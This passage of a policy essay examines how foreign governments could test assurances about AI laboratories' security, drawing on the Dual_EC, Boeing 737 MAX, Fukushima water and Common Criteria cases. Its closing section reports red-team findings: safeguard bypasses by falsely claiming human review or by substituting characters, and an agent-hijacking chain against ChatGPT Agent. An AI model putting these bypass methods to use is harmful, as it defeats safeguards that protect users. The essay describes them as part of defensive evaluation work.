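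The NSA supplied the points P and Q. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), published by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, describes how this happened. In October 2004, NIST staff asked where the points came from and were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. By 2005, NIST and the industry committee drafting a parallel standard knew that a trapdoor was possible. They added a procedure for generating other points but recommended the originals, and an implementation had to use the originals to pass the government's validation scheme. More than 50 validated products included the method. Reuters reported that the US government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to put it in a toolkit for programmers.

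Researchers showed in 2006 that the random-number generator's output was slightly biased, a fault that should by itself have disqualified it. Discarding more bits of the output would have removed the bias and also made the trapdoor impractical. The NSA argued that no fix was needed, and NIST agreed.

In 2007 the researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the attack at a cryptography conference, and the security writer Bruce Schneier publicised it. NIST replied in a letter that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and that "we have no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time". This letter is about the closest example in the encryption record to an assurance a government might give about an AI laboratory. NIST seems to have been sincere, but it had not established who generated the points or how, so its lack of evidence gave readers almost no reason to believe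 that the numbers were unknown.

NIST endorsed Dual_EC until September 2013, when news reports based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC. It removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014 (NIST, 2014) and from the final version the following year. The NSA has declined to discuss the matter and nobody has published d, so the case for a trapdoor rests on strong circumstantial evidence.

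### Seven reviewers and one foreigner

To repair its credibility, NIST asked its Visiting Committee to convene a panel of outside experts. The panel's terms listed international partners among the people NIST needed to reassure, but only one of the seven members, the cryptographer Bart Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium, worked abroad. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) describes his inclusion as notable. US advisory committee law prevented the panel from writing a joint report, so each member wrote a separate one.

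The separate reports differ on how much the panel had seen. Vint Cerf of Google wrote that the panel had "completely open access to any documentation requested", and thought NIST had probably been too hard on itself. Edward Felten of Princeton praised the officials' frankness but noted that some relevant documents were still under legal review. Preneel wrote that he had not seen the source documents. He concluded that NIST had been negligent, but said he had too little information to decide whether it had also been complicit in introducing a back door.

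The Visiting Committee's short summary left out that last point and commended NIST as forthcoming, open and transparent. Preneel could sign a separate text, which is the only reason readers abroad know that the question stayed open. Assessors of an AI laboratory could easily leave out such a point if they had to agree on one joint text. The right to publish a separate opinion may matter as much to foreign readers as a seat on the panel.

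Preneel's nationality may have had little to do with it. He took part remotely, had not yet put his own questions to NIST, and blamed some of the gaps on the tight schedule. Felten, an American, judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. NIST then employed no expert on elliptic curves, and he faulted it for deferring to the NSA, which knew far more about them. An allied government that sends generalists to review a laboratory's defences would be in NIST's position. The panel's remit covered NIST's procedures but not the NSA's, so nobody with access to the NSA's files examined the suspicion.

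A NIST employee told the review panel that NIST had asked whether it thought the method had a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether the method *could* have one. Felten pointed out that NIST could have chosen P and Q itself in a public ceremony, using a procedure that anyone could check for randomness. Foreigners would then not have needed to trust the NSA. Theft, tampering and secret copying of an AI model are harder to rule out by design. But an honest government can describe the arrangements that would make secret access difficult, such as who holds the keys and who can read the logs. This gives foreigners more to test than a statement that the government knows of no such access.

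### The bill arrives at ISO

In 2014, the year after the Snowden disclosures, the NSA proposed two more ciphers, Simon and Speck, as world standards. It had designed them for devices with little computing power, and the American delegation submitted them to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national bodies vote on standards. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017), a Reuters report based on interviews and emails, found that more than a dozen of the experts involved feared the NSA wanted the ciphers approved because it could break them. Asked whether it could, the agency replied, "We firmly believe they are secure." Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said he did not trust the designers. A German delegate reported that all seven German experts were very concerned, and asked how companies could rely on algorithms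 from a source that had recently compromised an ISO standard.

ISO postponed the process twice. In the first ballot of member countries, 15 approved, 8 disapproved and 26 abstained, one vote short of the two-thirds required. The Americans then dropped the lightest versions, which had been the ciphers' main attraction, and circulated a 22-page explanation of the design, which delegates had wanted since 2014. A second ballot passed by 15 to 7, with Germany, Japan and Israel still opposed, but a third failed, with 14 in favour and 8 against. In April 2018 the countries at the working group's meeting voted 8 to 4, with 4 abstentions, to cancel the project. ISO told Tech Monitor afterwards that the ciphers were probably finished, though this was not yet final.

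As in models of biased advisers, objections from allies carry particular weight because these governments had no wish to embarrass Washington. Russia, by contrast, supported the ciphers in the first round of comments. Many countries abstained. Most countries lacked the expertise to judge a cipher, and a handful of well-equipped ones decided the outcome. If the same holds for AI, a home state would have to persuade a few capable foreign institutions, and many other governments might follow them or take no position.

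Besides distrust, delegates cited the missing design rationale, the small safety margins and the lack of any clear need for the ciphers. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, thought there were legitimate questions about the need. The working group stressed that its decision was not a verdict on the ciphers' security. Several delegates named Dual_EC as their reason for opposing the ciphers, but given the other objections, the episode cannot show how much of the opposition came from Dual_EC alone.

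Nobody has shown that Simon or Speck contains a back door, and the NSA may well have been telling the truth. If so, its earlier deception led others to distrust ciphers that had no back door. The British delegate Chris Mitchell supported the ciphers because nobody had managed to break them, although he told Menn that trust in American government participants was "now non-existent". He did not have to trust them because a cipher's design is public and any competent mathematician can attack it. A laboratory's defences are mostly secret, so a foreign expert who distrusted the government would have no such independent reason to accept its assurances.

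### What Washington openly has at its AI laboratories

Most of what is known about the American government's access to AI models comes from press releases and published orders. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported OpenAI's January 2025 announcement that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would use the model. All three laboratories work on the American nuclear arsenal. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3. The laboratory listed the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats among the uses.

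A model can run on a government computer only if its weights are there in some form. The announcements do not disclose whether the weights are encrypted, who controls the keys, or whether officials could copy or modify them. A claim that the US government had no copy of any leading company's model would therefore have been doubtful from August 2025, but the deployment would not contradict a denial that the government had *undisclosed* access.

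The June 2026 executive order, with its government preview and classified threshold, extends this access to models before their release. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the voluntary framework could become the foundation for more substantial oversight, and advises developers to consider allowing for the preview in their release schedules.

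Government access of this kind is not new, nor is it necessarily improper. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, compares the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which lets the EU's AI Office demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The European powers are compulsory but rest on a published statute, so a foreigner can learn more about their limits than about those of the voluntary American preview, which depends on a threshold that outsiders cannot see.

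Ten days after the order, the US government showed how much power it has over a lab even without a licensing scheme. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed Anthropic by letter to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The department cited national security, and there was a disagreement over a flaw that might let users bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic, which had launched Fable 5 three days earlier, could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it suspended access for all customers.

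For foreign reviewers, how easily the suspension came about matters more than how long it lasted. A single letter to one company was enough, and its wording covered allied officials and the foreign staff of private evaluators as much as anyone else. A home state could invite foreign observers into a laboratory, take credit for openness, and shut them out overnight when a review became awkward. Reviewers who want their access to count as evidence would need a commitment that such a letter could not override, or at least a prior agreement that they may publicly withdraw their signatures if their access is interrupted.

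Anthropic clashed with the Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. After the G7 summit in June, Trump said the company was no longer a national security threat. RUSI suggested that the tension might have eased only temporarily, or only in appearance. Trump's remark did not by itself lift the designation or end the lawsuit, so foreign customers learned little from it about the company's legal position.

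The dispute can support opposite conclusions about hidden access. A company that fights the Pentagon in court over how the military may use its model looks unlikely to have secretly handed over a copy. But RUSI argues that a company just designated a risk has little leverage to refuse the next "voluntary" request, and that laboratories without a shared standard have to negotiate alone. It also notes that being a trusted government partner can be commercially valuable. Both the pressure and the commercial reward encourage laboratories to grant access, and neither gives them a reason to publicise it.

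### Laws that can compel secret help

Both the United States and China have laws that can require a company to help intelligence agencies and keep that help secret. The main American law is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, including Section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners outside the country. The main Chinese law is the National Intelligence Law of 2017.

| | United States | China |
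|---|---|---|
| Who must help | Companies that carry, store or handle communications | All organisations and citizens |
| What agencies can require | Information, facilities or assistance needed for surveillance | Support, assistance and cooperation with intelligence work |
| Who approves | A special court, which under Section 702 reviews the programme's yearly rules, not each foreign target | The intelligence agencies, within their legal powers |
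| Secrecy | The company must protect the secrecy of the surveillance | Those who help must keep what they learn secret |
| Recourse | The company can challenge a demand before the special court | Anyone can report abuses to the authorities |
| Penalty for refusing | Contempt of court | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution |

The FBI can also demand certain customer records through a national security letter, without a judge's approval, and can forbid the recipient to mention it. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security agencies, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when those agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes.

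American surveillance laws apply more readily to customers' queries than to a laboratory's weights, which are not communications. The Frankfurt bank still has reason to worry, because its staff are foreigners abroad, the people Section 702 is meant to reach. China's duty to cooperate, as written, is broad enough to cover both queries and weights. Chinese officials point out that the same law requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect rights. Critics reply that the duty is so vague that a company has little ground to refuse.

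American companies have somewhat more room to resist. They can challenge orders in court and publish, in broad bands, how many they receive. But a court fight over an order may stay secret for years, and if a band begins at zero, customers cannot tell whether the company has received any orders. A laboratory's denial of secret access is therefore weak evidence in either country.

These laws and the deals and orders of 2025 and 2026 show what governments can do openly and what they might be able to do in secret, but they do not show that any government has concealed access to an AI laboratory's weights or systems. The Los Alamos deployment is disclosed access. The June directive used government power to take access away from foreigners and gave the government none. Neither proves that a hidden channel exists, and openness about Los Alamos does not rule out other access.

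### Reading a record made of exposed cases

A list of exposed cases such as Crypto AG and Dual_EC cannot show how often governments abuse products that others trust, because it omits both the deceptions that were never discovered and the products that were sound. Doubts about sound products are seldom settled. The NSA also chose the starting values for a set of elliptic curves in NIST's digital signature standard. Preneel reported that most experts believe those curves have no back door, but Felten could not rule one out. The agency had improved other standards, including parts of the DES cipher in the 1970s, though it also weakened DES by pressing for a shorter key.

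Secret access can also take a very long time to come out. Suppose that governments have secret access to twenty products and that each secret has a 2% chance of being exposed in any year. The public would know of about two after five years and about thirteen after fifty. At the same invented rate, someone who thought it 50% likely that a government had secret access to a particular laboratory's systems should lower that only to 47% after five years without a disclosure. Frontier AI models have been worth an intelligence service's attention for not much longer than that, so the lack of disclosures so far is very weak evidence that no such access exists.

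Uneven disclosure also distorts comparisons between countries. Two states could each have secret access to twenty products, yet the record would show ten cases for one and one for the other if the first had a press, a parliament and leakers who exposed more of them. American cases are prominent here partly because so much of the American record has leaked, so a shorter Chinese list would not make a Chinese assurance more believable.

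Even the cases that became public did so partly by luck. A copy of the CIA's internal history of Crypto AG reached the press. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* recounts that Swiss intelligence destroyed correspondence with foreign partner services between 2011 and 2014, against the rules on keeping it, while other files survived in a former army command bunker. The investigating committee could not be sure that all the important documents still existed.

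Exposed cases are better evidence of how concealment works than of how common it is. They establish that a handful of officials can keep such a secret from ministers, police and overseers for decades, and that allies may share it. They are weaker evidence of whether reviews succeed, because successes may not be made public. The Swiss police failed to identify Crypto's owners, and NIST's panel met only after the Snowden leaks. But the Swiss Defence Department found the insecure equipment that Omnisec had sold to the government, and fixed it without telling the public. If a government discovered secret access at an AI laboratory and quietly ended it, outsiders would have just as little evidence that the review had worked.

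## Case comparisons: foreign reviewers of another country's industry

Most of what is known about the encryption cases comes from leaks. In other industries, governments have openly invited foreigners to check their assurances, or asked foreigners to rely on them. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, foreign regulators stopped taking American certification of the aircraft on trust. Japan asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, to review its plan to release treated water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. About three dozen states have agreed to recognise each other's certificates under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products.

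| | 737 MAX | Fukushima water | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouched | The American regulator, partly on Boeing's word | The Japanese government and the plant's operator | The certification body of the issuing state |
| Who came in | Nine foreign authorities on a joint panel, and Europe's regulator separately | The IAEA with outside experts, and later Chinese and Russian representatives | Usually no foreigner for a given product, though members assess each other's certification bodies |
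| What they could see | Boeing's certification files, and for Europe's regulator the aircraft in flight | Treated water, seawater and fish, which laboratories could test separately | The certificate and a public report |
| Could they dissent in public? | Yes, panel members did not have to agree, and each regulator could keep the aircraft grounded | Yes, China rejected Japan's assurance and banned its seafood | Yes, two members objected to a cap on recognition |
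| Who changed their conduct | Europe's regulator began checking for itself | China eased its ban, then halted imports again | Members lowered the level they recognise |

### Boeing 737 MAX: many approvals, one source

An airliner's home regulator certifies its design, and regulators elsewhere usually accept the result with limited checks of their own. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing's home regulator, certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. By then, a 2011 safety agreement between the European Union and the United States had progressively reduced the role of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in projects that the FAA approved. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, acknowledged this to a European Parliament committee, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). After the aircraft was grounded, Europe refused to accept the FAA's certification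 with only limited checks, which Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings* described as a break with convention.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new software function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly. When EASA validated the aircraft, it had not received adequate notice that MCAS was either new or critical, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

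The FAA did not understand MCAS well either. It had delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the MAX to Boeing, whose engineers made findings on the FAA's behalf. After the crashes, the FAA convened an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel accepted that most aviation authorities delegate in this way and that it can be safe with proper supervision. But it found that the FAA office responsible had too few specialists and knew too little about MCAS to judge independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers.

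MCAS changed during development, and parts of the safety paperwork were not updated to match. The description of MCAS was also dropped from the draft flight crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilots' training needs was not fully aware of the system. The panel thought the board would not have known that its information was incomplete.

EASA came close to simply following the FAA, which had itself largely followed Boeing. The United States and Europe issued separate approvals, but on MCAS both relied mostly on Boeing's analysis. When several governments vouch for an AI laboratory, a foreign ministry should therefore ask how many of them gathered their own evidence.

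The panel also found that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft, which let the MAX meet some requirements dating from 1967 and exempted unaffected parts from reassessment. The rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their combined effects. Christopher Hart, who chaired the panel, wrote in a covering letter that compliance with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". A laboratory could likewise satisfy every item in a security standard and still be open to an attack that combines several small weaknesses.

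Some of the assumptions behind the certificate were American. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. The panel pointed out that this assumption did not allow for different training requirements abroad. A pilot needs 1,500 hours of experience to join an American airline, but some countries let co-pilots start with only a commercial licence. An American assessment of security at a laboratory's own data centres could similarly mislead a foreign government whose agencies run the model on servers elsewhere.

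### From reliance to independent checks

Foreign regulators continued to rely on the FAA after the first crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive about procedures for pilots, and the aircraft kept flying. The JATR later observed that other countries' regulators depend on the home authority to act in their interest at such moments, and that the home authority judges risk by its own methods. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing total deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and EASA followed on 12 March, a day before the FAA. The FAA may only have wanted firmer evidence linking the two crashes, but foreign regulators had decided not to wait for it.

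The JATR did most of its work between May and September 2019. Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, led 28 members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA's members had worked on certifying the MAX. The team, which included Chinese members, spent two weeks intensively studying certification documents and data held by Boeing, an American national champion.

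The members did not have to agree, and the FAA received a compilation of their recommendations. Their criticism of the FAA was more credible because the FAA had commissioned the review and chosen its terms. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the outcome a blow to the agency's long-standing primacy among the world's regulators.

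Restrictions on sharing safety information, on the grounds that the accidents were still under investigation, made the panel's work slower and less thorough. The panel also could not judge mechanics' training because none of its members knew enough about maintenance. Foreign reviewers of an AI laboratory would probably face similar restrictions on information, on national security grounds.

The JATR could not restore confidence in the 737 MAX. The FAA had asked it to review how the flight controls had been certified, and had made clear that its work was not meant to inform the decision to let the aircraft fly again, so foreign regulators had to base that decision on other grounds.

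EASA had already chosen to make its own assessment. It told the FAA in a letter of 1 April 2019 that there would be "no delegation", according to the BBC's *Europe will not accept US verdict on 737 Max safety*. Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety* lists EASA's conditions: it had to approve Boeing's design changes itself, complete a broader review of the design, and sufficiently understand the crashes, and crews had to be adequately trained.

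About 20 EASA experts worked on the Boeing 737 MAX for around 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They audited Boeing and the company that supplied the flight control computer, and ran their own flight tests. They also found a wiring problem that the original certification should have caught. A failure in one bundle of wires could have moved the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, without a command from the pilots.

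Ky said that EASA "did not rely on others to do this for us", which was almost true. Although the agency was determined to check everything for itself, it needed Boeing's engineering simulator, and the pandemic limited its access. For one kind of failure, it therefore relied partly on tests by other authorities and planned to complete its own later.

In the end EASA and the FAA required the same changes to the aircraft and broadly the same training. The main differences were that EASA explicitly allowed pilots to stop a stick shaker (a device that vibrates the controls to warn of a stall) if it had gone off by mistake, and temporarily banned the use of the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. EASA's approval was still much better evidence than the one it had given before the crashes, because this time it had studied the flight controls itself and could easily have said no.

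Governments let the MAX return at different times. The FAA approved it in November 2020, and the Brazilian and Canadian regulators also did so before EASA, which approved it on 27 January 2021. Some European countries still had their own bans in place then. China took the longest: its regulator set its conditions in December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. The pandemic and a trade dispute with Washington may explain part of the delay. But China had been a member of the JATR, so joining the review did not commit it to accepting the aircraft.

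For the MAX, independent checking replaced reliance on the FAA. Joint review did not restore that reliance, but the JATR did give a believable explanation of how the old arrangement had failed. The change may outlast the MAX. AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reported Ky's statement that the crisis could bring a "very strong change" in the hierarchy among regulators. In 2021 he said that EASA would take a more independent role in judging American products.

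### Fukushima: samples that anyone can test

Foreign reviewers started checking Japan's plan to release treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant about two years before the release began. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), had been storing large volumes of contaminated water in tanks since the meltdowns of 2011. A treatment system called ALPS removes most of the radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, so Tepco planned to dilute the treated water and release it gradually into the Pacific. The Japanese government vouched for the plan, but it was hardly neutral, because it had controlled Tepco since rescuing the company in 2012.

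The IAEA formed a Task Force of its own staff and outside experts, including some from China and South Korea. The Task Force examined Tepco's safety assessment, the work of Japan's nuclear regulator and the accuracy of the monitoring data. According to a later IAEA announcement, the agency found in July 2023 that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and that the radiation would have a negligible effect on people and the environment.

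A sceptic could compare the IAEA to Kydd's mediator who wants only peace. Its statute gives it the task of promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy, so it might be reluctant to find that a nuclear operator could not dispose of its water safely. The agency's laboratory comparisons partly answer this objection. The IAEA says they are meant to build confidence in data from Tepco and the Japanese authorities.

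In March 2022 IAEA staff watched as samples were taken from the tanks holding the first batch of water for release. Different laboratories then tested the samples separately and compared their results and procedures, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds Fukushima water sampling meets requirements*. If Tepco had understated the radioactivity, the other laboratories' figures would have shown it, so each laboratory can vouch for the result from its own measurements. But they all depend on the same samples, which might differ from the water Tepco later pumps into the sea. NEI Magazine reported that the IAEA also checks tritium levels at the plant before and during releases. These checks make it harder to substitute different water.

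None of this persuaded China at first. China banned all Japanese seafood on 24 August 2023, the day the release began. It had been the largest buyer of Japan's marine products, taking ¥87.1 billion worth in 2022, or 22.5% of those exports. In 2024 it bought ¥6.1 billion worth, all of it non-food goods such as pearls and ornamental carp, according to Nippon.com's *Japan's Marine Product Exports in 2024*.

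In September 2024 Japan and China announced an understanding that the IAEA would expand its monitoring to let China and other countries take part in independent sampling, and that China would gradually resume imports of Japanese seafood. The first sampling took place at sea near the Fukushima Daiichi plant in October. The wider programme covers diluted water, seawater and fish, according to the IAEA, and lets outside laboratories verify the results.

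In June 2025 Chinese customs lifted the ban on seafood from most of Japan. Customs said that long-term international sampling and independent Chinese sampling had found nothing abnormal, TRT World's *China partially lifts ban on seafood imports from Japan* reported. Seafood from ten prefectures, including Fukushima and Tokyo, remained barred.

China stopped trade again in November 2025, just after it had resumed. The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had angered Beijing with remarks about a possible conflict over Taiwan, according to Jiji Press' *15 years on*. The sampling still continued, and in February 2026 Chinese and Russian representatives helped select seafood for testing at a port in Fukushima Prefecture. In November the IAEA published the laboratories' results, which it considered consistent with its 2023 conclusions, according to the automated news service AiSeek's *IAEA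 Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026).

When Tepco began its 25th release of Fukushima wastewater in October 2026, the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online still described the water as contaminated and the decision to release it as unilateral (*Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean*, 2026).

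### Disbelief or political pressure?

The order of these events helps to separate doubts about the water from political use of those doubts. The 2023 ban began with the release, so it fits either motive. The 2025 easing followed new measurements, but also an agreement with the government of Takaichi's predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba. The halt in November 2025 followed a quarrel over Taiwan, with no sign of a bad sample, so it is not evidence that Beijing had stopped believing the data.

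A senior official at a Japanese food manufacturer told Jiji Press that China was using seafood as a "political diplomatic card" without scientific basis. His industry had suffered from the ban, so he was hardly impartial. But Jiji Press also noted that China raised tariffs on Australian wine in 2020 after relations soured, and that Canada and Norway had come under economic pressure too. The timing supports his claim more clearly for the second halt than for the original ban.

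The customs announcement of June 2025 is the best available evidence of what Chinese officials thought of the water. China had condemned the release for almost two years, so admitting that its own samples were clean went against its known bias. By Myers's reasoning about biased advisers, this makes the admission more convincing than the same finding from Japan. But the evidence is somewhat weakened because China had by then agreed to reopen trade and needed a justification.

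Exporters also had to provide a Japanese government certificate showing that their goods had passed an inspection for radioactive materials. Beijing was apparently willing to rely on Japanese paperwork once it had independent samples to compare it with. A rival's independent measurements may therefore make the home state's statements more useful.

China's purchases of seafood were as political as its statements, so a government's purchases don't necessarily reveal its beliefs better than its speeches do. American officials should therefore hesitate to treat a Chinese ban on American companies' AI models as evidence that China doubts their assurances about those companies' security.

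Fishers and seafood exporters also bore much of the cost of the ban, although it was Tepco and the government that had vouched for the water. In Fearon's terms, a penalty ties a government's hands only if it falls on whoever gave the assurance. Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026) reports that Japan's national federation of fishing cooperatives still opposed the release in August 2026, complaining of lost markets and inadequate state support, which clean samples could not remedy. Opinion polls are better evidence of what ordinary people believed about the water than either the ban or the protests.

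### Common Criteria: recognition up to a modest level

Foreign reviewers seldom inspect products under the Common Criteria. A manufacturer states what its firewall or smart card is meant to withstand, a licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body certifies the result. The other members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation. They assess each other's certification bodies rather than each product, so they rely more on procedure than on evidence about a particular product.

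The Common Criteria arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, according to its *News and Events* (2025). Many of them accept certificates but issue none, and only 18 states were issuing them as of March 2023. Similarly, a few countries with the necessary expertise decided the votes on the NSA's ciphers.

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher number means the evaluation was more thorough, which does not necessarily make the product safer. At EAL2, evaluators study the product's basic design, test it and consider attackers of limited ability. At EAL4, they also examine source code. The highest levels require formal mathematical methods and resistance to very capable attackers.

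CCRA members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4. Since September 2014 the general limit has been EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by BSI, the German certification body. Members can recognise certificates on a different basis if they strictly follow a collaborative protection profile, a shared set of requirements for one type of product.

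The CCRA Management Committee wanted comparable, reproducible results, and its *Vision Statement* (2012) proposes basing recognition on the "achievable common level" of the shared profiles. In *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a blogger for the evaluation company atsec inferred that some nations no longer trusted other nations' certificates at the levels they had previously accepted. Atsec sold evaluations, so it had a commercial reason to dislike a lower limit, but the *Vision Statement* records that two member states also disagreed with the EAL2 cap.

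These explanations are compatible. A deep evaluation depends heavily on the evaluators' skill and judgement, which makes it hard for another testing laboratory to reproduce. It also gives a lenient certifier more room to pass a weak product, and foreigners are unlikely to notice. RAND had a related difficulty with the security of AI laboratories, as its experts agreed about weak attackers but much less about states. If governments treated AI laboratories as they treat computer products, they would recognise each other's assurances about security against ordinary criminals, but not against intelligence services.

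Members of a smaller group can trust each other more. A set of European states signed a separate agreement, SOG-IS, to recognise higher levels for some products, such as smart cards, that their laboratories knew well. The global arrangement has much more varied members, including the United States, India, Qatar and Ethiopia, but not China or Russia.

The arrangement also lets members refuse to recognise a certificate if the product will protect classified information, and states generally have their own agencies approve equipment for that purpose. Anyone who examines such equipment closely enough to judge it may learn how to defeat it. The certifier may have ties to an intelligence service, as in the United States, where the NSA runs the Common Criteria scheme. After Crypto AG, few governments would want a foreign agency to decide which equipment protects their secrets.

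Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, although it still accepts other members' certificates. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant, because security also depends on architecture, situational awareness and quick responses to threats. Since 2019 the arrangement has archived certificates after five years. An AI laboratory would be even harder to certify, because its staff, software and suppliers change all the time, and an accurate assurance could be wrong within months.

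### Where AI laboratories differ

Foreign reviewers could do little harm with what they received in these cases. An engineer who spent two weeks with Boeing's files might have learned some commercial secrets, but could not have taken the aircraft itself. Japan could give a Chinese laboratory a bottle of treated water and lose nothing. An AI company has no equally harmless sample to offer, because a copy of the weights is what a thief wants, and a reviewer might make one unnoticed.

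The FAA could invite Chinese officials to join the JATR because they posed no great threat to the aircraft. At an AI laboratory, the same invitation would bring in a possible thief. The host could restrict what reviewers see, as arms inspection agreements do, but the reviewers would then have less evidence for the findings they sign.

Foreign regulators stopped relying on the FAA's assurances within three days of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, because 346 people had died in accidents that nobody could hide. The theft of an AI model might stay hidden, and governments could go on accepting a worthless assurance for years.

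The reviewers of the MAX and of Fukushima also didn't have to ask whether the home government had undisclosed access of its own and would obstruct anyone who came close to finding it. EASA was looking for unintentional mistakes by the FAA, and the IAEA was testing water.

Refusing an assurance also protects a foreign government less in AI than in aviation. EASA could protect European passengers by grounding the MAX, and Boeing had to answer its questions if it wanted the aircraft to fly in Europe. A government that bans an American model protects its own agencies from backdoors and eavesdropping, but the ban does not stop criminals from stealing the weights in California and using them against its hospitals. On theft, therefore, an ally may do better to accept a partial review and press for improvements than to refuse, as EASA could, until it is satisfied.

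## Observed practice: what governments have checked at each other's AI labs

Governments have tested many AI models since 2024, including foreign ones. Almost all of these tests examined what a model can do, what it refuses to do and how easily a user can trick it. Such behavioural tests can occasionally expose tampering, since a strange answer may reveal an altered model. They provide almost no evidence about theft or undisclosed state access, because copying a model's weights does not change how it behaves.

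| Arrangement | What officials examined or asked about | What became public | Did it cover protection of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with American labs | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Selected findings, some released by the companies | Not in any published finding |
| American-British tests, 2024 | Biology, cyber and software skills, and one model's safeguards | Two joint reports | No |
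| International network's exercises | Knowledge, languages and AI agents | Summaries by the network | No |
| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek | Performance, misuse and political content | A full report | No, anyone can download these weights |
| China's registration of AI services | Mainly illegal or politically unwelcome content | A list of approved services | Barely |
| EU requests, August 2026 | Security practices | The law limits what officials may reveal | The law allows it |

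### American tests of American models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, needs the companies' consent to test their models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) described these five as all the major American frontier labs, though the list omits Meta. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weaker safeguards, which help testers tell whether a model is unable to plan an attack or just refuses to.

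The total shows how much work CAISI has done, but not how often it found fault. To estimate CAISI's false-assurance rate, a foreign ministry would need the number of adverse findings and some later check on the favourable ones. It would also want to know whether CAISI queries the models through the companies' online services or runs them on its own computers, which would require a copy of the weights.

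The public findings concern the products that customers use. Testers working with Anthropic got past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses, according to SecureWorld. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could control that computer for the session and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

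These findings show that CAISI's staff can find serious problems and get companies to fix them. But a company has much more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed overnight than one it could not fix. Companies would often be unable to fix weak protection of model weights quickly, since they may need years to rebuild their data centres and replace their suppliers.

CAISI would also need different people to check a laboratory's defences. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights includes bribery and planted employees, which cannot be detected by questioning a model. Congress made up to $10 million available in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, while Britain had given its own testing body an initial £100 million. The external auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord may inspect sites instead.

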